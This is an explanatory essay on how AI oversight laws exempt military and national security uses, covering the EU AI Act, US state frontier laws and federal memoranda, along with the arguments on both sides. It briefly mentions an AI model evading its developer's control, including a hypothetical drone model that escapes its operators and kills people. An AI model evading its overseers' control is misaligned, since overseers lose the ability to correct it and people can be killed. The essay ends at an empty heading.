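# Military exemptions from AI safety oversight and the risk of error in defence AI

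## What the military exemptions say and how far they reach

A military exemption is a clause that wholly or partly excludes military, defence or national security uses of artificial intelligence from an oversight regime. An oversight regime is a law, order or formal agreement that lets a body outside the developer or user check an AI system or demand information about it. The main regimes date from 2024 to 2026, and nearly all of them contain a military exemption or have the same effect because they do not mention military uses.

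Armed forces use several kinds of AI. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once an operator has activated it. More recently, armed forces have begun to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Contractors usually build weapons and targeting software for a military customer, but AI companies sell frontier models to almost anyone, so the same model can be subject to civilian rules in a hospital and exempt from them in a military headquarters. The wording of exemptions therefore matters more than it did when military software was a separate product.

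Legislators write exemptions in three ways. An exemption by use depends on what someone does with a system, regardless of who they are. An exemption by user releases a body, such as a defence ministry, from the law whatever it does. An exemption by definition of harm keeps the developer under the law but excludes certain military or governmental consequences from the dangers the developer must assess and report. The European Union exempts by use, and three American states exempt by definition of harm. Exemptions by user are easy to overlook because they tend to appear in a law's definitions of whom it binds.

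### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and puts separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The military exemption is in Article 2(3), which has three parts in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*.

The opening part of the exemption excludes areas outside Union law from the Act and preserves the member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with exercising them. This mostly restates the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states alone.

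The central part exempts an AI system when a company places it on the market, somebody puts it into service or somebody uses it, so long as that step is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds whether or not the system has been modified and whatever type of entity is involved, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as the armed forces. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the three terms. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system in the Union. Putting into service is supply for first use, including an organisation's own use of a system it built. The Commission reads "use" broadly, as any deployment at any later time. The exemption can therefore begin to apply at the sale, on the first day of operation or on any day after that.

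The last part deals with systems that stay abroad. Article 2 otherwise applies the Act to foreign providers and users if people in the Union use their system's output, but not if that use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European ministry could take target lists from software on a server in Virginia, and neither the ministry nor the American company providing the software would have any obligations under the Act.

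The exemption widened during the legislative process. The Commission's original proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", wording that ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes in arguing for a clearer text. Later changes added defence and national security, along with wording on modification, types of entity and foreign output.

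"Exclusively" looks strict. Read alone, it would cost a system the exemption as soon as it had one civilian customer. "Where and in so far" pulls the other way, because it ties the exemption to each act of supply or use and leaves the product's general character aside. The Act's preamble resolves most of the tension. Preamble paragraphs, or recitals, guide interpretation without creating duties of their own, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* covers each way a system can cross the line:

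- A military system that someone puts to civilian, humanitarian or police use comes under the Act, even if the use is temporary. The body making the new use must ensure that the system complies.
- A system on sale for both military and civilian purposes is under the Act, and its provider must comply. Armed forces and intelligence services remain free to use it for their own purposes outside the Act.
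- A civilian system that someone uses for military purposes is outside the Act for that use, with or without modification.

Anyone who moves a military AI system into civilian use has to check it first, but nobody has to check a civilian system, or notify or ask anyone, when it moves into military use. Yet a model tested on office work may behave quite differently when an intelligence cell gives it drone footage.

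### One product, six situations

The Commission's guidelines give the example of dual-use software that recognises people at a distance from camera images, which the Act calls remote biometric identification. The table shows how Article 2(3) and Recital 24 apply to such a product in different situations. The second, third and fourth situations come from the guidelines, and the others are further applications of the same rules.

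| Situation | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A company sells the software only to an army, which guards its bases with it. | Outside the Act, for company and army alike. |
| The company offers the software to police forces and to an intelligence agency. | The company is the provider of a dual-use system and must comply. |
| The agency, or a private contractor working for it, runs the software live over a city square to gather intelligence. | That use is outside the Act. |
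| The police run it live over the same square to find suspects. | Inside. The Act bans this except for a few listed purposes, and then requires prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. |
| The army lends its own version to the police for a weekend festival. | Inside for that weekend. The police must verify compliance before they switch it on. |
| The army buys the civilian version and retrains it to pick out people to attack. | That use is outside the Act. |

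The third and fourth situations can involve the same cameras, code and passers-by, and differ only in purpose. In practice, the body running the software is the first to decide that purpose.

That decision is hard even when made in good faith. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), notes that EU law defines public security, ordinarily a police matter, in nearly the same terms. The Court distinguishes threats to national security as more serious, and as present or foreseeable rather than general and permanent. A company cannot know when it sells a system which kind of threat its customer will face.

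Vogiatzoglou also argues that the clause conflicts with higher law. The Court held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, so EU law still applies when a state involves private companies, but Article 2(3) exempts private entities too. If the Court agreed with her, contractors working for intelligence services could fall under the Act again, and data protection law already binds many of them. Her argument is strongest for surveillance and border control. It is much weaker against the exemption for weapons, because the ruling concerned communications data and the treaties treat defence separately.

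She doubts that the exemption will change much in practice, because few companies will find it profitable to build one system that complies and another that does not. Recital 24 partly supports her, because a company can sell one compliant product to both civilian and military customers. But that compliance covers the product only as sold, and the army in the last row of the table retrained it after buying it.

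It is unclear how far the exemption reaches general-purpose models. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", while two neighbouring paragraphs on research exclude "AI systems or AI models", so the legislators could have named models in Article 2(3) too. On the plain wording, a company that offers a frontier model in Europe keeps its duties for the model even when defence ministries are among its customers. It is less clear whether the same holds for a model that a company trains solely for a ministry. The omission of "models" suggests that the Act covers it, but the ministry could argue strongly against this from the opening part of the clause, which concerns national security powers, and only the Court could settle the question.

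The exemption covers a staff officer's military use of an ordinary chatbot as well as systems designed for war. The European Commission's short summary, *Scope and objectives*, leaves out such uses when it describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions. The article excludes matters relating to national defence without any such condition.

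The AI convention exempts systems by use, in looser terms than the EU's. Its defence clause lacks the word "exclusively", and unlike Recital 24, the article doesn't address systems that move from one use to another. The condition on national security has some force because other treaties also apply. As Verfassungsblog notes, the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general exclusion for national security, so a state whose security service violates rights with an AI system remains liable under it. The AI convention adds no duty to test the system or explain it to anyone.

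### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and each law's exemption is in its definition of harm. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It is a disclosure law, which the legislature intended "to create more transparency" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Under both, a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

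Much therefore hangs on what counts as a catastrophic risk, and Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found the two definitions identical. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

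- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this late addition among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

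The exclusion in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the engrossed text of SB 315) matches California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirm that the exclusion is in the enacted law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike California, Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028.

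The word "lawful" makes the exclusion widest for accidents, which safety laws mostly exist to prevent. If federal officers used a frontier model to commit a crime, the harm would still count. But if a model directing drones in a lawful operation escaped its operators' control and killed sixty people, the government would have a good argument that the risk arose from lawful activity and so falls outside the definition. The exclusion would seldom be needed for a decision-support system. A mistaken strike, however many people it kills, meets none of the three conditions if a person meaningfully reviews each target and the software stays under control.

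In other respects the exclusion is narrow. It applies only to the federal government, so a foreign army's use of the model still falls within the definition. The developer also keeps its main duties. For example, it must still assess whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, because many people outside the federal government will use the model.

The laws may also reach military uses through their rules on incidents. All three list four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are defined by reference to catastrophic risk, so the exclusion applies to them as well. The other two are not: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. As the laws are worded, the developer of the drone model above would have to report the deaths within 15 days in California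 and 72 hours in New York or Illinois, even if nobody had to count the risk beforehand. The developer would first have to learn of the deaths, which is doubtful on a classified network. The laws also let companies black out parts of published documents to protect national security, provided they keep the full version for five years.

Illinois also exempts government bodies through its definitions. A "frontier developer" must be a "person", which covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. If the Pentagon trained a frontier model itself, the Illinois duties on developers would not apply to it.

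### Federal rules and the White House Accord

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, for the federal government's own AI when it has a high impact on people's rights or safety. It does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a category defined by an information security statute that predates frontier models.

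The statute defines such a system mainly by function: intelligence, codes and ciphers for national security, command of forces, weapons, or anything critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that hold information classified for defence or foreign policy also count. Routine administration, such as payroll and personnel management, does not count as critical to a mission. The exemption again depends on use, so it covers some Pentagon systems and not others. A Pentagon program that checks pay slips generally falls under the civilian rules, while one that ranks targets falls under separate instruments such as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

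Two federal initiatives of 2026 brought frontier models closer to government scrutiny, but neither covers the government's own military uses. The earlier one, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), was issued on June 2. It often mentions the military, as an owner of networks to defend and an examiner of other people's models. It gives the Secretary of War and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. It also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, to use a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create any mandatory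 licensing requirement.

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on the companies' position: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The executive order contains no military exemption because no section requires anyone to test, audit or report on AI that the armed forces use themselves.

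The early access could in theory come with limits on what the government does with a model, since the order makes that access subject to "use" requirements among other protections. Outsiders could not check whether it did, because the framework had not been made public. The order allowed 60 days for designing the framework, and on September 9, more than a month after that deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the President to publish it.

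The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, followed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

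The reported commitments apply only to the companies. None covers what a government does with a model after delivery, but none excludes military customers. The controls cover deployment, which includes supplying a model to the Pentagon, so an external auditor could ask a company how its monitoring works on a military contract. The auditor could not require the Pentagon to answer.

### China and the twenty-jurisdiction survey

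China's published texts have a similar effect but work differently. The Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply under Article 2 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they don't cover an army that builds a model for its own staff, though the article never mentions the army. The Data Security Law of 2021 explicitly exempts the military as a user. Its Article 54 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

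There is less evidence about jurisdictions beyond the large powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Israel, India, Japan, Brazil and the European Union. They report that carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but do not say how many jurisdictions have them. They give these carve-outs as one reason for leaving defence out of their study. The other is that states often govern military AI through unpublished instruments, so a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist.

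Only 22 percent of the civilian AI provisions they mapped are legally binding, and they found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In most of these countries, removing the military exemption would therefore only bring the armed forces under guidance and strategy papers that bind hardly anyone.

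## The case for exempting the military

Defenders of military exemptions argue from legal competence, the chain of command, speed, secrecy, expertise and the law that already binds armed forces. Each argument could support either of two conclusions. The narrower is that civilian rules, written for an open market and enforced by civilian regulators, should not apply to military AI. The wider is that nobody outside the armed forces and the government that commands them should check military AI. A country can accept the narrower conclusion and still let a parliamentary committee, an auditor with security clearances or a specialised court examine its military software.

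### Legal competence and the history of the EU clause

The EU's member states made the legal argument for an exemption while negotiating the AI Act. They argued that the Union had no authority to regulate national security because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves it to the member states.

In the second half of 2021 Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It added national security to the Commission's exemption, which had covered only military uses. In the explanation ECNL quotes, Slovenia cited Article 4(2) as the reason for exempting national security. For military uses, it argued that defence policy is subject to public international law, "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

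The governments also wanted to respond to the *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, which had left private companies under EU law. Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog that they first did so in 2021 with a broad exception that also covered private companies, in a proposed law on electronic privacy. That law's fate remained uncertain, and the exception reappeared in the AI Act in almost the same words.

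The governments' ambassadors unanimously agreed their version of the regulation on 18 November 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) also justifies excluding national security by the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) cites minutes of the ambassadors' meeting, in which France's representative insists that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

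The European Parliament resisted the governments' wording of the exemption. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) shows that in September 2023 Spain, which then held the presidency, asked the other governments whether they could move towards Parliament's position. A second Council note, from 24 November, reports that Parliament still seemed to have "no flexibility" to accept the governments' wording. Spain proposed redrafting the part of the clause on national security and leaving the part on military and defence activities unchanged.

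Parliament eventually gave way. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* describes governments, led by France, insisting on a broad exemption for military and defence systems. But judging by the drafts, the hard bargaining was over national security, especially surveillance of public places and borders. The exemption for weapons seems to have passed with little argument. Even ECNL kept an exemption for military operations in its proposed amendment, which Access Now and European Digital Rights backed.

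Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks, was blunter about the governments' motive, telling Hendrix (2023) in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* that they "don't want their hands tied". He added that the treaties already set the limit and the clause mainly changes who applies it, because national courts can rely on an exemption in the Act itself, while enforcing the treaties requires the EU Court. The change is probably smaller than he suggests, because national courts can refer questions about the Act to the EU Court, and courts of last instance usually must.

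Article 4(2) settles which level of government may regulate national security, so it supports an exemption from EU rules but not from oversight by a national parliament, auditor or court. Even the case for an exemption from EU rules has limits. ECNL quotes the Court's finding that a national security purpose alone does not free a state from EU law, and argues that the Act's basic requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, do not interfere with security policy. This argument is persuasive for a face recognition system from a commercial supplier, but less so for a weapon, because how accurate a weapon must be is itself a question of defence policy.

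### Command and accountability

In the United States, the legal argument starts from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gives his administration's version. It attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, even a competent outside regulator does harm, because voters did not choose it to direct the armed forces and its approval gives a commander someone else to blame when a system fails.

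Analysts outside the administration share much of this view. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, both place responsibility with commanders and agency heads. Horowitz writes that experts from both parties have argued for years for human accountability in the chain of command, and he finds more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced.

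Nguyen and Horowitz both want some oversight of the executive. Nguyen wants Congress to write limits on national security AI into law and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz warns that accountability works only if "the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances", and doubts that everyone will trust this White House to do so.

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. The president's command is therefore a strong argument against regulation by states such as California or New York, which cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without Congress's consent, but a weak one against regulation by Congress or a body it creates. An outside body that could test systems and report on them, but not block them, would leave the chain of command intact. It might even strengthen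 it, because senior leaders can hold commanders to account only for failures they know about.

The memorandum's paragraph on accountability is also narrower than its supporters suggest. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting civil liberties and Americans' privacy. It does not list mistaken strikes abroad. A separate paragraph requires testing and reliable, controllable systems, but does not specify who is accountable if those systems fail.

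### Speed and the cost of waiting

The administration accuses its predecessors of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded their own with little regard for human oversight. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the argument more fully in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and they argue that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write. Machines also spare people the risks of combat. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the operation to recover its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

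Their account of Russia's lead is not entirely consistent. They write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, but later say that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The case for hurrying depends a good deal on which claim is right, and on whether rivalry leaves as little time for review as they assume.

Supporters of an exemption weigh risk differently from civilian regulators. When a civilian regulator holds back a product, its maker usually loses some sales and its customers lose some convenience, but approving a dangerous product may lead to deaths, so delay looks like the safe choice. In a war, people can also die because a commander lacks a capability.

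In a hypothetical case, a system that shoots down attacking drones would save three soldiers a week, and an outside review would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to about 78 deaths, so the review would be worthwhile only if it prevented failures that would kill more people than that. A six-month delay to software that sorts job applications would kill nobody, so even a modest chance of finding a serious fault would justify it. A single rule on waiting times would be wrong for at least one of these systems.

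The case for exemption is weaker in peacetime, when a six-month delay leads to deaths only if a war starts before the system is ready. It also depends on who is harmed by errors. Commanders who field a faulty interceptor mostly endanger their own side, so they have strong reason to be careful. Faulty targeting software mostly endangers civilians on the other side, who have no say in whether faster deployment is worth the risk.

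The need for speed is a good argument against open-ended approval before use, but a much weaker one against a check that has a deadline or runs while the system is in service. The EU recently faced a similar problem with permits for defence industry projects. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU agrees to accelerate defence industrial base ramp-up and simplify defence procurement* quotes the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, promising a wait of at most 100 days "instead of up to four years". Civilian rules had been slow, but the EU kept the permit requirement and gave authorities 42 working days to decide. If they miss the deadline, approval is automatic, so an understaffed authority may check very little.

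Bondar and Mande want evaluation before deployment and analysis after each mission, and they would begin experiments with autonomy on the armed forces' own training grounds. They do not ask for less testing either, but they do not propose that anyone outside the military carry out the evaluation.

### Civilian rules that reach exempt users

Deborah Cheverton, who worked at Britain's Ministry of Defence for fifteen years, thinks armed forces rely too much on their exemptions. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, she argues that civilian rules can burden defence even where they do not apply to it. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the paper.

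She describes three routes:

- **The market.** Armed forces buy what civilian companies make. Rules on general-purpose models can change the model that a defence ministry later adapts, and limits on police surveillance can shrink the market for tools that intelligence services also need, which raises the price.
- **The courts.** Judges interpreting civilian laws may restrict what security services can do at home, or settle who is liable when a military system causes harm outside operations.
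- **Cost and exposure.** Suppliers pass on the cost of compliance. A public register might leave out a military tool but list the commercial model beneath it, and a hostile intelligence service with access to the register would know which model to study.

Cheverton presents these as possibilities, so they are better evidence of what defence officials should watch for than of problems they already face. She wants defence officials to help write civilian rules, and armed forces to adopt civilian technical standards, risk assessments and assurance tools wherever they can, because sharing them is cheaper than developing separate ones. She does not conclude that the exemptions should be wider.

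In NSPM-11, the administration orders a new policy for AI in national security systems and directs its drafters to "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian agencies, to the extent appropriate. If many of the civilian rules also suit military systems, the dispute is largely about who enforces them.

### Secrecy and expertise

Suppose a targeting model fails to recognise trucks under a particular kind of netting. A safety inspector needs to know that, but an enemy who found out could use the netting to hide its trucks. The documents most useful for oversight are often the most damaging if leaked. Civilian regimes such as California's work largely through publication, which suits such documents poorly. NSPM-11 accordingly provides for a classified annex, and for publishing its test methods only "where appropriate".

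This is a strong reason to keep military test results out of public registers and away from inspectors without clearances, but a much weaker reason to keep out every inspector. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that under the AI Act, police and migration agencies, which also have secrets to keep, must register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the database that only an independent authority can see. The legislators could have considered something similar for parts of defence. In the United States, congressional committees already receive classified information about weapons and intelligence programmes.

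The argument from expertise is that civilian regulators do not understand war. An authority that inspects machinery and toys has no good way to judge whether an interceptor can tell a missile from a decoy, especially when the answer depends on tactics and what the enemy does next. According to Nguyen, the Biden administration routed voluntary testing of frontier models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. NSPM-11 brings testing in-house and calls for standard methods and a dedicated test range.

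Again, the argument mainly shows that the inspectors must be qualified. An outside body can hire retired officers and weapons engineers. The armed forces also lack some of the expertise needed to assess frontier models. Officers know what a system has to do in battle, but many of the people who know how large models tend to fail work for AI companies and research institutes. Nguyen describes the government as a customer for a technology "it did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The White House memorandum orders special hiring and a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, which suggests that the administration sees the same shortage.

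The defenders' reply is that outside bodies leak, delay and second-guess, however expert they are and whatever clearances they hold.

Leaks are a danger, since everyone who reads a secret report is another target for foreign spies. But the contractors who build these systems already handle much of the same information, and NSPM-11 calls for models from several suppliers. A small permanent team of inspectors would add few to the people with access. Deadlines can limit delay, though some checks would then be shallow.

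The objection that outsiders will second-guess commanders is harder to answer, because security clearances do not address it. An inspector with months to review a decision may condemn a commander who had minutes and poor information. Officers who expect this may hesitate, or avoid a useful tool because its records could be used against them. The objection applies most to outside review of individual strikes and least to outside testing of software before it is used, because an error rate in a test does not depend on a commander's judgement under fire. It has some force against outsiders deciding whether a known error rate is acceptable for a particular mission, and defenders of an exemption can reasonably want the commander to decide that. But the commander still needs an accurate figure, and an outside tester has less reason than the programme's own managers to understate it.

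### The law that already binds armed forces

Armed forces that use AI are still subject to the law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish between combatants and civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions before they strike. Cheverton treats this law, rather than domestic legislation, as governing AI in operations. She is right in one obvious sense, because ordinary product safety law treats a death as a sign that something has gone wrong, which makes it a poor fit for weapons designed to kill enemy soldiers.

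Some of this law applies before a weapon is deployed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, China, Britain and every EU member state are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

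States organise weapons reviews differently, but the reasoning usually goes as follows:

1. Military lawyers establish what the weapon does and how the armed forces expect to use it, with help from engineers and sometimes doctors.
2. They check whether a treaty that binds the state bans it outright, as treaties ban biological weapons and blinding lasers.
3. If no treaty does, they apply the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if its nature is to cause unnecessary suffering, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target, or if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires.
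4. They approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on its use near towns.

AI makes the third step difficult. The lawyers need test data to decide whether a system can reliably hit only military targets, and a model's accuracy can change with the terrain, the season or the enemy's camouflage. Retraining can change it again, so a review of one version may reveal little about the next. A state also has to decide that the system is a weapon, means or method of warfare before it will review it. A decision-support system doesn't fire anything, so a ministry could class it as ordinary software and never review it. Analysts at CSIS identify a similar gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They argue that people still read it as a policy on drones and munitions, although the software that assigns targets increasingly selects them too. They would extend the directive's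 definition to cover that software.

Weapons reviews are also internal. Article 36 does not require a state to use an outside reviewer, publish the result or even disclose that a review took place. The reviews are a fair reason to spare armed forces a second, civilian approval process, but they cannot show that outside checks are unnecessary, because outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough a review was.

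Courts martial try members of the armed forces for offences such as disobeying orders, neglecting their duty or unlawful killing. The prospect of a trial gives individuals a stronger reason to take care than most civilian regulators can, but the trial comes only after the harm. Rosamunde van Brakel, a Brussels academic, made a similar complaint about surveillance, telling Maggiore and colleagues that oversight of public-sector AI mostly "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". A court martial also needs a defendant who did something wrong. If a model misidentifies a building, and the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all follow the approved procedure, there may be nobody to convict and no court responsible for examining the software.

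## The case against the exemption and the remedies its critics propose

Critics of military exemptions accept that armed forces are subject to law, but object that an exemption removes the duties that would show whether a system complies with it, such as testing the system before use and keeping records that someone outside the programme can read. Civil rights groups are mostly concerned with surveillance and other state power over people at home. Other critics fear catastrophe, and point out that the exempt uses include those in which a failure could kill the most people. These critics recommend overlapping remedies but disagree sharply about which dangers are real.

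### Necessity and proportionality

European courts do not let a government override a basic right merely because it cites national security. Judges ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether something less intrusive would serve it equally well, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice let states order phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic data, but only for a limited time, during a serious and genuine threat to the state, and subject to review by a court or independent body.

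The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wanted the AI Act to assess each national security exemption for "strict necessity and proportionality" instead of applying a blanket exclusion. A security service that wanted to run face recognition in a railway station would then have to show why it needed that system there, whereas under a blanket exclusion it only has to name its purpose. ECNL feared that services would use the exclusion to bring back practices the Act bans.

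ECNL's main example was Pegasus, the phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally supplied for national security. Governments allegedly also used and abused it in ordinary law enforcement. ECNL concluded that nobody can define a technology in advance as serving only national security. The limits of a military purpose are also unclear. ECNL asked whether a peacekeeping force that scans a crowd with face and emotion recognition has a military purpose, and found no answer in the drafts.

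ECNL's amendment still exempted military operations, but it later took a stricter position. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) summarises a joint article by Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. They opposed blanket exemptions for military and defence systems too, and asked for risk and impact assessments before deployment and throughout use.

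The exclusion only partly avoids the courts' test, because the European Convention on Human Rights still applies and a judge can still ask whether a surveillance measure was proportionate. But the judge needs to know how often the system picks out the wrong person, and the Act's duties on testing and record-keeping would have produced that evidence. The convention also offers less protection against weapons than against surveillance. A Belgian watched by the Belgian security service can sue, at least after finding out, but the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike abroad usually has little chance of success, because human rights courts have often declined to apply the convention to combat outside a state's territory.

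The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American group that signed ECNL's paper, makes a related objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a framework that prohibited some uses, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no such framework for protecting rights, and that it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens" although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. The title slightly overstates the change, since NSPM-11 still requires testing and controllable systems. But the change does show that a restraint is weak when the president can remove it by signing a new memorandum.

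### Where failure would do most harm

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on AI, but exempted military and national security systems from most of the order. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argues in *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) that these systems have some of the greatest potential for catastrophe because they are meant for life-or-death situations. It concludes that standards for them should be "at least as rigorous" as civilian ones. It adds that NIST already has experience with security work, since it writes standards for detecting chemical, biological and nuclear materials.

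Critics and defenders of the exemption both appeal to high stakes, so the stakes alone do not settle the matter. Suppose a military system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people. That is an expected ten deaths a year, and an outside review that halved the chance would save five of those lives. The review is not worth the delay if the delay leads to 78 deaths, as in the earlier example of the drone interceptor. If the chance of failure is 1 in 50, the same review saves 100 lives a year and is worth the delay within the first year.

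The critics need evidence of how often military programmes fail badly, and of whether outside oversight reduces those failures. The history of military work on pathogens, nuclear weapons and automated weapons is the obvious source, but AI safety writers have seldom built a full argument on it. The Future of Life Institute argues from the stakes alone. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, do use nuclear history, but mostly as a model to follow. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) credits the Cold War with the first serious methods for deciding how safe a dangerous technology must be.

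The argument from the record needs four premises:

1. Military programmes that handled dangerous technology in secret have had serious accidents and concealed some of them, as Soviet authorities did after anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979.
2. The lack of outside inspection helped to cause some of these accidents, made them worse or stopped others from learning from them.
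3. Military AI programmes work under similar conditions.
4. Outside inspection of those programmes would prevent more harm than it caused through delay, leaks and distraction.

If all four claims are true, governments should not exempt military AI from outside inspection. The first is the easiest to establish, but it proves the least. Civilian laboratories and reactors have accidents too, so military disasters have to be compared with the record of similar work under closer oversight. Some military programmes also have good safety records, and it matters whether outside bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board contributed to them.

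The third premise is an analogy that overstates the danger of faulty targeting software in one way and understates it in another. An escaped pathogen can spread on its own, while the software does harm only as long as somebody keeps using it. But a software update can put the same fault into every unit on the same day, while a leak starts in one building. Even if the argument succeeded, it would support only outside inspection, not civilian rules.

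### Pausing AI with or without the armed forces

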